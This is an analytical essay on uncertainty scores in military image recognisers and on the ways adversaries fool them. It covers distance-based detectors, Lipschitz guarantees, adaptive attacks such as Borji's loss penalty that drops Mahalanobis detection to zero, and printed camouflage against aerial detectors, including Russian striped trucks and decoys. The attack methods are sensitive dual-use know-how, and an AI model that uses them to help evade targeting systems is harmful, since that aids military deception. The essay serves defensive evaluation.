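With the wheels covered, the posterior samples disagree strongly about the launcher, so a flag based on disagreement would catch it. The crew then exaggerates the wheels and leaves the tube exposed. The model has no more information about tubes than before, and the spread of logits has grown slightly. But nearly all the logits are now well above zero, so the predicted labels almost all agree. The calculation already uses the model's exact posterior, so a better approximation could not improve the result.

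The linear model fails because strong evidence for a known class can outweigh a feature the model has never learned about. It doesn't meet Gal and Smith's second condition, and Bayesian inference alone doesn't ensure that a model will. They note that other kinds of model can also meet their conditions, including ones that compare an input's features directly with those of the nearest training examples.

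## Scores based on distance from the training data

The Bayesian model accepted the launcher with exaggerated wheels, although no real truck looks like that. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, not on how far it lies from the training data. Distance-based scores measure how far it lies from the training data. They compare an image's features, the numbers in one of the network's inner layers, with the features of the training images, and flag the image if it is far from all of them.

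### Three ways to measure the distance

Suppose the trucks in the training data average 2 on the wheel feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on the tube feature, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The launcher scores 5 on wheels and 2 on tubes. That puts it 3 standard deviations from the average truck on wheels and 10 on tubes, for a combined distance of √(9 + 100) = 10.4. A real truck that scores 3 and 0.1 is 1.1 away, so a threshold of 3 separates the two.

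This is the Mahalanobis distance. With many features and several classes, its formula is

d(x) = min_c √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

where f(x) is the image's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to networks that were already trained. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence caught 32.5% of house numbers, and the distance in the last layer caught 54.5%. Detection rose to 96.4% when they combined several layers and nudged each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

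The method also caught 95.8% of CIFAR-10 images altered by a strong label attack, but that attack did nothing to keep the distance small. An attacker who wants to keep it small can follow the same gradient that the defender computes for the nudge, taking many steps instead of one.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, makes distance part of the training. Its designers, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the softmax layer with one reference point per class, called a centroid, which is a running average of the features of that class. Each class gets a score between 0 and 1:

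K_c = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Here e_c is the centroid, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. At σ = 0.1, a mean squared difference of 0.001 per coordinate gives a score of 0.95, and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.08. The scores don't have to add up to one, so a launcher can score near zero for all four vehicle classes.

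Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) ends in a Gaussian process instead. This layer predicts the logits for a new image from the training images, giving more weight to those with similar features. It also outputs a variance, which grows as the new image's features move away from those of all the training images. The network averages its softmax probabilities over that spread of logits, so a large variance lowers its confidence. When trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP detected house numbers with an AUC-PR of 99.0% and CIFAR-100 images with 90.5%, compared with 96.4% and 88.8% for an ensemble of ten networks. SNGP took about a sixth of the ensemble's time per image.

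SNGP only approximates a Gaussian process, and its uncertainty far from the training data can shrink as the training set grows. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained it on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million, none of them in the gap, it was the same there as elsewhere. An army that collected more truck photographs could therefore make such a recogniser more certain about launchers too. They proposed an alternative, DUE, which uses a different approximation that avoids this problem.

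### Feature collapse

All these scores depend on the network giving unfamiliar objects different features from familiar ones, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. A network learns to separate trucks from tanks and can discard everything else. If no training vehicle has a launch tube, the network may ignore tubes and give a launcher nearly the same features as a truck. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it makes the launcher's distance from the training data small even without a disguise.

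Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with two measurements that normally stay within a few units of zero. Only the first determines the label. A classifier that ignores the second is the best possible one for this task, but it won't react if the second measurement jumps to 1,000. The classifier can't learn from the training labels whether it should react, because that depends on what the measurement is. For example, it should warn about a wildly abnormal medical reading but not about the surface temperature of a distant planet.

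Feature collapse can stop a score from flagging unfamiliar inputs without lowering accuracy much. In the 2021 tests, one method that fed a network's features into a Gaussian process classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from images of house numbers was 49.8%, no better than guessing. A version designed to resist collapse had an AUROC of 95.9%. However, the two versions used different architectures, and a second method reached 87.6% without protection against collapse, so that protection may not account for the whole gain.

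The protection is a two-sided limit on how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents collapse by requiring different images to have different features. The upper limit, called a smoothness or Lipschitz limit, keeps a small change to the image from moving its features far. A recogniser needs both, because a network that gives every image the same features satisfies the upper limit but cannot flag unfamiliar images.

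DUQ encourages this behaviour with a training penalty that applies when its scores respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. The penalty raised its AUROC for house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7%. Without it, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which scored 90.6%, so measuring distance alone did not improve the result. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that collapse still seems mathematically possible, because the penalty controls only one direction of change at each point. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose structure guarantees both a lower and an upper limit on sensitivity.

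SNGP uses residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If each g stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1, then n blocks scale any distance by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For ten blocks, that range is 0.35 to 2.6 at α = 0.1, but 0.001 to 58 at α = 0.5.

In practice, Liu and colleagues allowed a factor of 6 in their image network, because tighter limits can reduce accuracy. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the two-sided guarantee disappears once the factor exceeds 1, although most work on such methods finds that larger values perform better. With ten blocks and a factor of 6, there is no lower limit, and the upper limit is 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. The theorem therefore doesn't explain SNGP's good experimental results on unaltered images.

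Even if a network satisfies both limits, someone has to choose the distance it preserves, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this is difficult for complex data such as images. Two photographs of the same truck, one shifted by a few pixels, can differ more in their pixel values than photographs of a truck and a launcher in the same spot. Liu and colleagues argue that the two limits together usually lead a network to preserve differences in meaning, but the inequality alone doesn't imply this, so it also depends on training. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cautions that the reliability of these single-pass methods depends on the architecture and on training choices.

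### What a smoothness limit guarantees

If a network does have a known upper limit L, it is easy to work out how much protection the flag has. Let d(x) be the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, and let the attacker add a change δ of size at most ε. The smoothness limit says that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lε

For any class average μ_c, the direct route from f(x) to μ_c can't be longer than a detour through f(x + δ):

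‖f(x) − μ_c‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − μ_c‖

The first term on the right is at most Lε, so the distance to each class average falls by at most Lε. The same is true of the nearest one:

d(x + δ) ≥ d(x) − Lε

The flag is certain to hold if d(x) − Lε stays above the threshold t, or equivalently if ε < (d(x) − t)/L. For a launcher at a distance of 5, with a threshold of 3 and a budget of 0.1, this requires L to be below 20.

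| L | Lowest distance the limit allows | Does the flag hold? | Largest change it is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | Yes | 2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | No guarantee | 0.02 |

At L = 100, the features could move by 10, twice the distance to the nearest class. The limit therefore can't rule out an attack, though this doesn't prove that one exists. A change with a Euclidean size of 0.2, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about one brightness step in 255.

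For the Mahalanobis distance, L has to include the division by each feature's spread. In the truck example, dividing the tube feature by 0.2 makes the score five times as sensitive to it. This is why the score responds to the tube, but it also lets an attacker change the score with a smaller change to the input.

Rescaling the features doesn't improve the guarantee. Dividing them all by ten cuts L from 10 to 1, but it also cuts the distance from 5 to 0.5 and the threshold from 3 to 0.3, so the flag still survives changes of up to 0.2. The guarantee depends on the gap between distance and threshold, divided by L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for labels, where the guaranteed radius is the top class's lead over the runner-up divided by L and a small constant. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee also covers wrong decisions. If feature collapse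 puts the launcher at a distance of 1, below the original threshold of 3, a smooth network will reliably accept it.

### Why real networks seldom have a useful limit

Every network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a finite L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing its exact value is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. The usual substitute is to calculate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors.

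The product is a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high because the layers don't all stretch the input most in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true limit is 1.

The error grows with depth. For ResNet50, a common image network, the product was already around 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product and the steepest response they observed on real images. For standard vision transformers, no upper limit exists, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other.

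*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives three values of L for a small network: 2,042 from the product, 801 from a more careful calculation, and 18.9 as the largest value observed. If L were 18.9, the launcher's distance could fall only from 5 to 3.1, and the launcher would still be flagged. An L of 801 doesn't guarantee this. Nor does the observed value, because an attacker searches for inputs where the network responds more steeply than it did in any test.

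Khromov and Singh blended the images with the steepest responses to look for worse cases, and the steepness less than doubled. Observed values are therefore probably much closer to the true value than the products are. But even if the steepness only doubled from 18.9, the launcher's distance could fall to 1.2, well below the threshold.

The alternative is to build every layer so that it can't stretch distances, which gives the whole network an L of at most 1. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses such networks to certify a novelty score. DUQ and SNGP offer no comparable guarantee in their usual form, and attacks by Zeng and colleagues showed that small changes to the input can defeat them.

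### Large changes that keep the label

The attacks described so far were mostly limited to small changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied changes so large that people can no longer recognise the object, while the network keeps its original, correct label. The change must be larger than a set size instead of smaller. At each step, the attack adjusts the image to strengthen the correct label. If the result is too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out to the minimum distance.

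The idea is related to the "fooling images" that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described in 2015. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies images and keeps the more successful ones, to produce images that people couldn't recognise but a network classified with high confidence. The search did not have to start from a picture of anything.

Borji's main tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network. The largest change had a Euclidean size of 16, or about 74 brightness steps for a typical colour value. At this size the pictures looked like coloured noise, but the network still labelled all of them correctly with nearly 100% confidence. A different network, VGG-11, recognised 48.5%. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8%, and they chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials. The 8% and 83% figures come from only 12 judgements, though accuracy fell steadily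 across the smaller changes.

Borji then tested three detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary images. One used softmax confidence, and another used an energy score, which depends on the overall size of the logits. Both flagged 0% of the altered images. The third, Mahalanobis distance, flagged 100%, even at the smallest setting, compared with 70% of real house numbers. The exaggerated wheels may explain the difference between the detectors. Strengthening the evidence for a class makes the logits larger, which gets an image past the first two detectors, but it can also move the image's features far from those of any real example.

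This advantage lasted only until the attacker took the detector into account. Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's loss, multiplied by a weight λ, and kept the size of the change at about 12:

loss = cross-entropy for the correct label + λ · d(x′)

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images that keep their label | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 11% |
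| Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by softmax confidence | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% | 1% |

A weight of 0.001 was enough to cut detection from 100% to 0% without lowering the attack's success rate or reducing the visible change. Larger weights eventually made the attack fail because the search could no longer keep the label, but the attacker has no reason to use them.

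The attack also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji had fitted to different images. Borji concludes that an attacker needs to know only that the defender uses a distance score, not the score's exact parameters. But the second detector used the same network, so the attacker still needed the network's weights.

Other versions of the detector fared no better:

- A detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of images when the attack targeted only the last layer. When the attack targeted both layers, it caught none.
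- A detector that compares the direction of an image's features with those of its nearest training examples caught none, even without the penalty.
- A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class first appeared to catch every image. Borji had set its threshold on the images used to fit it, and on new images it flagged 77% of ordinary ones. With a correct threshold, it caught none of the images from the adapted attack.
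- On an adversarially trained network, which resisted small label attacks on 45% of images, the same small penalty again cut detection from 100% to 0%.

The initial success of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the network. Before any penalty was added, it detected 43% of the altered images on a small vision transformer at a change of about 12, and 50% at 16. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, confidence and energy again detected none, and Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all. But Borji ran the adapted attack only on CIFAR-10.

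An attacker would find this much harder without the network's weights. Borji measured how often a second network kept the original label on images built for the first. The rate was about 97% for handwritten digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet photographs, where it fell to zero as the changes grew. Borji also cites an earlier study by Nie and colleagues that found rates below 5% at ImageNet scale. Military images are closer in complexity to photographs than to digits, so keeping the weights secret may be a real obstacle to such attacks. The test is stricter than an adversary's task, though, because it counted only the original label, while any confident label could suppress a flag, and because Borji built each attack on one network instead of several.

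A more basic limit of these results is that every test image began as a familiar object that the network classified correctly, and the attack then made it unrecognisable. An unfamiliar vehicle such as a launcher has no correct class, and its features may start far from every class average. The tests show that a distance score can accept an image that looks like nothing in the training data, but they don't measure how hard it is to bring a new object within the threshold.

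### When the change can be visible

Researchers usually keep changes to an image small so that a person looking at it won't notice them. That restriction makes sense when an altered photograph has to get past a human reviewer, but a vehicle crew may not face one. If operators see only flagged images, they won't see how strange the vehicle looks in the others.

Smoothness limits offer little protection against changes of this size. Suppose a vehicle fills a quarter of a CIFAR-sized image and paint changes each of its colour values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean size of the change is then about 8.3. For the launcher at a distance of 5 with a threshold of 3, the flag is certain to hold only if L is below 0.24. A correct certificate for changes of size 0.2 would not apply to this paint.

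A conspicuous pattern may draw the attention of a scout or an operator watching the video feed. The people in Borji's pilot usually knew when they couldn't identify an image. An operator who checks even a random sample of the accepted targets might catch errors that weren't flagged. The crew can also change less of the image than Borji's attack, which could alter every pixel, including the background.

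## Camouflage patterns and decoys seen by cameras

Sunlight, haze, the lens and the sensor alter how a painted or printed pattern appears in a camera image, so a change that works on a stored image may fail outdoors. Researchers have tested many printed patterns, but nearly always to hide an object from a detector or change its label, not to lower an uncertainty score.

### From pixels to paint

A digital attacker computes a change for one known image. A painted pattern has to work in images that no camera has taken yet, so attackers optimise a single pattern over many simulated views. If δ is the pattern, t is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting, and L is the attacker's loss, the problem becomes

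minimise the average of L(f(t(x, δ))) over all t

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method and tested it on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, using 100 photographs of each. Both objects fooled an image classifier from a wide range of viewpoints. The attack aimed to change the label the classifier assigned. The paper acknowledges that simulated views only approximate real ones.

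Cameras capture less of a printed pattern's fine detail from farther away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) considers a 2-metre-wide decal made of a 256-by-256 grid of coloured squares, seen by a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 cm. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so roughly seven squares in each direction blur into one pixel. Patches can also become less effective over short distances. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, which falls when it misses objects or reports false ones, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 metres away from a printed patch.

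Angle and light have less predictable effects. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested patches on household objects indoors. One patch, facing the camera, cut a detector's confidence in a tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting the patch 30 degrees about one axis restored the confidence to 0.60 or 0.77, depending on the direction, but tilting it about another axis left much of the effect. A second patch stopped working once the scene was bright enough to overexpose the image, but its digital copy worked at every brightness.

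Coloured light was the hardest condition to simulate. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp digitally. The detector's average precision was 14% in the simulated scene and 40% in the real one, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effect.

Printers also can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then limited the attack to colours the printer had produced. This raised the attack's success against three of six image-segmentation models and lowered it against some other models. A defender therefore can't assume that printing will weaken a pattern.

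### Patterns seen from above

Aerial images are the closest match to what a drone's recogniser receives. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested patterns inserted into overhead images of aircraft. The team, which included a researcher from the Dutch defence ministry, compared each optimised pattern with random noise of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft can hide it whatever the pattern. The table shows the average precision of YOLOv2, a common detector, where 100% means it found the same aircraft as in the unaltered images.

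| Position and width of the pattern, relative to the box around the aircraft | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the aircraft, 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The 10% pattern covered only 1% of the box's area, yet it hid many aircraft that noise did not hide. Adhikari and colleagues tested it only digitally, though they expected a printed version to have a similar effect. They also cite Aurdal and colleagues, whose patterns made a classifier label military ships as civilian.

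An aircraft that the detector misses never receives an uncertainty score, so a novelty flag can't catch it. Designers could also refer weak detections to an operator, but in one image of jet fighters, the optimised patterns cut the detector's confidence to 0.14 for one jet and 0.04 or less for the rest. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably also send operators many patches of empty ground to check.

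Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patterns and filmed three real cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Some patterns were sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and others were strips on the ground around the car. The patterns were again meant to hide the car by lowering the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present.

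On a side street, the roof patterns lowered the average score by 66% to 80%. The ground strips lowered it by 57% for a grey car and 25% for a white one, although the strips had worked better than the roof patterns in digital tests. In a car park, the roof patterns lowered the average score by 25% to 79%. A 25% reduction would lower a car's score from 0.90 to about 0.67, still above the detection threshold of 0.5.

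Du and colleagues had full access to the detector and optimised the patterns on images of the same street and car park. An army would seldom know so precisely where and how an enemy drone will film. The researchers also did not film cars carrying a printed random pattern. In their digital tests, random patterns alone cut the score by 22% to 51%, so part of the physical effect may come simply from covering the roof.

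In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University tested patterns meant to cause false detections and suppress real ones nearby. The patterns worked well in digital tests, where one cut a detector's average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 71%. The team also put printed patterns on a Jeep and on the ground in the Mojave Desert and filmed them with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They did not find a single frame from the desert in which a pattern worked as intended.

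The most likely reason the printed patterns failed outdoors is a mismatch in size. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30 cm pixels, or 48 metres on the ground, but the largest printed sheets were 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, shrinking the pattern or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The team made most of its patterns without simulating changes in size, and reports that adding such changes did not help. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert footage. The result shows that a pattern can easily fail outdoors, but a state with more time and a copy of the enemy's detector might do better.

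*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats physical measurements from Du and colleagues, so its physical results add no independent support for the positive finding. Its table of these results cites their work, and the frame counts match. Only the digital tests are new. In those tests, an adversarial pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern cut it to 20%. By that measure, nearly three quarters of the drop came from placing any pattern on the roof.

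Shrestha and colleagues compared every success rate with that of a control of the same size. Most of the apparent success against detectors then disappeared, and no detector had a net success rate above 2.6%. They also tested printed decals and detected no effect, but their upper limit on the physical success rate was 13.3%, above the simulated rate of 12.1%. The test therefore can't rule out that the printed decals work as well as the simulated ones.

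### How much of the effect survives printing

Two 2019 studies tested printed patterns at closer range. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* used a printed shirt to hide a person. *APRICOT*, from the US research organisation MITRE, used 60 printed patterns, each designed to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patterns in public places.

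| Study | Aim | Measure | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial T-shirt!* | Hide a person | Success rate | 74% | 57% |
| *APRICOT*, Faster R-CNN | Create a chosen false object | Success rate | 50% | 17% |
| *APRICOT*, Faster R-CNN | Create any false object | Success rate | 89% | 43% |
| Du and colleagues, roof patterns on the street | Hide a car | Reduction in score | 71% | 66% to 80% |
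| Du and colleagues, ground strips | Hide a car | Reduction in score | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Hide objects and create false ones | Average precision | 71% → 2% | No effect seen |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Hide a vehicle | Net success rate | 12.1% | At most 13.3% |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to everything, so no fixed correction can be applied to a digital result. Some of these gaps also reflect differences in set-up. The pattern usually filled about 2% of the image in the *APRICOT* photographs but was often much larger in the digital tests. Among small patterns, the success rate for the chosen object was higher in the photographs than in the digital tests (15% compared with 7%), but the rate for any false object was lower (41% compared with 80%).

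Newer studies have tested camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, but mostly on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% on a 1:18 model, lower than in simulation, and attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed an 18 cm printed car in projected scenes, and had too few test images to report a reliable average precision.

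Tests on a scale model can show whether a pattern still works when printed and applied to curved surfaces, but they can't reproduce a hundred metres of haze, or mud and wear. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) used a full-size Audi, but the cameras were at ground level, as on a self-driving car. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) designed patterns that resemble military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim they would hide anything outdoors. All five studies tried to prevent detection, and none reports trying to lower an uncertainty score.

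### Uncertainty scores and printed patterns

No published physical experiment appears to have used a painted or printed pattern designed to lower the uncertainty score of a deep ensemble, a Bayesian network or an evidential network. The evidence that an adversary can suppress these scores comes from digital experiments. Physical studies show that some patterns still work after printing, but it is an inference that a pattern designed to suppress uncertainty would too.

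*APRICOT* comes closest, because a printed disc is an unfamiliar object and the detector sometimes labelled it as a familiar one. The MITRE team tested whether uncertainty could expose these errors. They adapted the dropout method of Feinman and colleagues, applying dropout only near the network's output. The test covered 4,428 detections, 273 of them from printed patterns.

The detector's ordinary confidence scores were distributed similarly for false and genuine objects, so a threshold on them would have done little to tell the two apart. The dropout score separated them well, and adding a measure of distance from the training data helped only slightly. The team suggests that many of the patterns failed to produce their intended label and left the detector's output near a boundary between classes.

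This is encouraging for a defender whose adversary ignores the uncertainty score, but it provides little evidence about an adaptive adversary, because the team did not optimise the patterns against dropout. Carlini and Wagner's digital attack had already defeated the original version of this detector. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) also uses a Bayesian network, in this case to defend against adversarial patches by locating them, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker targets the network's uncertainty.

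Physical suppression might be easier than forcing a specific label, because a launcher's crew needs only some confident label that suits them. In the *APRICOT* photographs, patterns produced some false object far more often than the chosen one. But suppression might also be harder than the studies suggest, because they count single images, while a drone may watch a vehicle for several seconds. If a pattern keeps the uncertainty score below the threshold in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it does so in 20 consecutive frames is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

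Real frames are not independent. A pattern that works from one angle will probably work a moment later, so the true chance would be higher. A weapon that holds fire if any frame is flagged is much harder to deceive than one that acts on its first confident classification.

### Trucks with zebra stripes

Around the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described Ural and KAMAZ trucks with zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of their outer surfaces, including the tyres. At the time, Ukraine was using drones to attack trucks and other supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

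Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from a drone's database would affect its detector. In Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys added that an AI may not recognise a striped truck.

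If these experts are right, the stripes should raise uncertainty. In the four-vehicle example, stripes that cover the usual cues might raise a truck's entropy from 0.33 to 1.28, above the threshold of 0.8. The novelty flag would then work as intended, and an operator who looked at the image would see a striped truck.

The crew's paint does the opposite of suppressing uncertainty, because it makes a familiar object look unfamiliar. It is closer to the underconfidence attacks that Ledda and colleagues describe. The paint helps the crew if the drone ignores objects it can't identify, or if the drone has no link to an operator and must stop when its uncertainty is high. If the drone does have a link, the paint could harm the crew, because the stripes are conspicuous. Newdick points out that engineers could train a drone to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like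 it.

A good estimator should report high uncertainty for a striped truck, but a real network may not. The detector might miss the truck, in which case there is no uncertainty score. It might find the truck and label it correctly because the wheels and outline are still visible. Ordinary networks are often confident about unfamiliar images, so it might also give a confident wrong label, in which case the paint would have suppressed uncertainty by accident.

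Nobody has published evidence of which outcome is most common, such as a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks on the same roads. The drones' software is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it computes an uncertainty score. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes and that Ukraine continually adapts to new camouflage, but declined to give specifics. On the US-made Hornet drone, the operator reportedly selects an object that AI may have flagged. Stripes could protect a truck by keeping the AI from flagging it, though an operator watching the video might still notice it.

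RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says that the camouflage's effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint changes the truck's heat signature. Newdick notes that the patterns may not hinder infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths.

Any benefit may also be brief. Humphreys said the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and make retraining necessary again. The swirling pattern may already be such a change. Newdick notes that developers can train quickly on simulated images, but that it's unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns. If the new images varied the paint widely enough, a network might learn to rely more on a truck's shape, which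 would make later patterns less effective.

In 2023, photographs showed Russian military planes with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. She did not say whether the models became less certain or made confident errors.

### Decoys that look familiar

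A decoy imitates something the enemy wants to attack. Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to attract missiles, according to RFE/RL. Miller (2026) reports the use of military mannequins in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, and warns that an AI system could mistake one for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army is making deception a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in its new concept of operations.

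A crude decoy may look unfamiliar, so a novelty flag could catch it, but a good decoy looks like the real soldiers or tanks in the training images. An estimator that gives a good decoy a low uncertainty score is working correctly, because the score measures only whether the image resembles the training data. The decoy therefore needs no adversarial pattern, and a better estimator might not help.

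How far any test could help depends on how much the sensor readings of decoys and real targets differ. Let P be the distribution of readings from real targets and Q the distribution of readings from decoys. Any test amounts to choosing a set A of readings to flag. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance d is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set:

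d = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

Since no set can have a larger difference than d, every test satisfies

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and d = 0.1, no test can detect more than 15% of decoys. The table gives an example in which readings fall into four groups.

| Reading | Real tanks | Decoys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outline, normal texture | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
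| Partly hidden, normal texture | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Blurred | 15% | 12% | −3 points |
| Unusually smooth surface | 5% | 15% | +10 points |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test flags every smooth surface. Among 100 tanks and 100 decoys, it would flag 5 tanks and 15 decoys and miss the other 85 decoys. The same limit applies to an ensemble, an evidential network or a person looking at the same image, because none of them can get more information from the image than it contains.

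A disguised launcher is usually far from this limit. If its launch tube is visible, the images differ greatly from images of trucks, d is close to 1, and a recogniser that accepts the launcher has failed to use information in the images. Printed adversarial patterns are often conspicuous too. The MITRE team trained a network to find them using ordinary photographs with synthetic patterns pasted in, and the network located the real patterns in *APRICOT* with an average precision of 94%. Training on patches of random noise worked almost as well, so shape and colour were probably enough to detect the patterns. An attacker could try to make the patterns blend into their surroundings.

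It remains unclear whether decoys deceive automatic recognisers in battle. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, argues that armies should aim similar deceptions at automated systems, but says that the effect on classifiers is proposed and has not been observed. Such systems may learn to recognise a false signature from confirmed examples, but Maurin suggests that a decoy could still use up an analyst's attention before the system rejects it.

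Even a mediocre decoy can be worthwhile if it costs much less than the missile fired at it. Maurin estimates that Russia's decoy drones, which carry radar reflectors, cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The defender loses money whenever it fires such a missile at a decoy, whether the recogniser's confidence was high or low.

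### What a second sensor changes

A second sensor can increase d, because the decoy then has to match the real target in both kinds of reading. An unheated mannequin may look right to an ordinary camera and wrong to a thermal one. Suppose d is 0.1 for the camera and 0.6 for the thermal sensor. If the two readings are independent for each kind of object, the combined distance is at least 0.6 and at most

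1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.6) = 0.64

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the upper limit on the detection rate rises from 15% to at most 69%, though a poor test may catch far fewer decoys.

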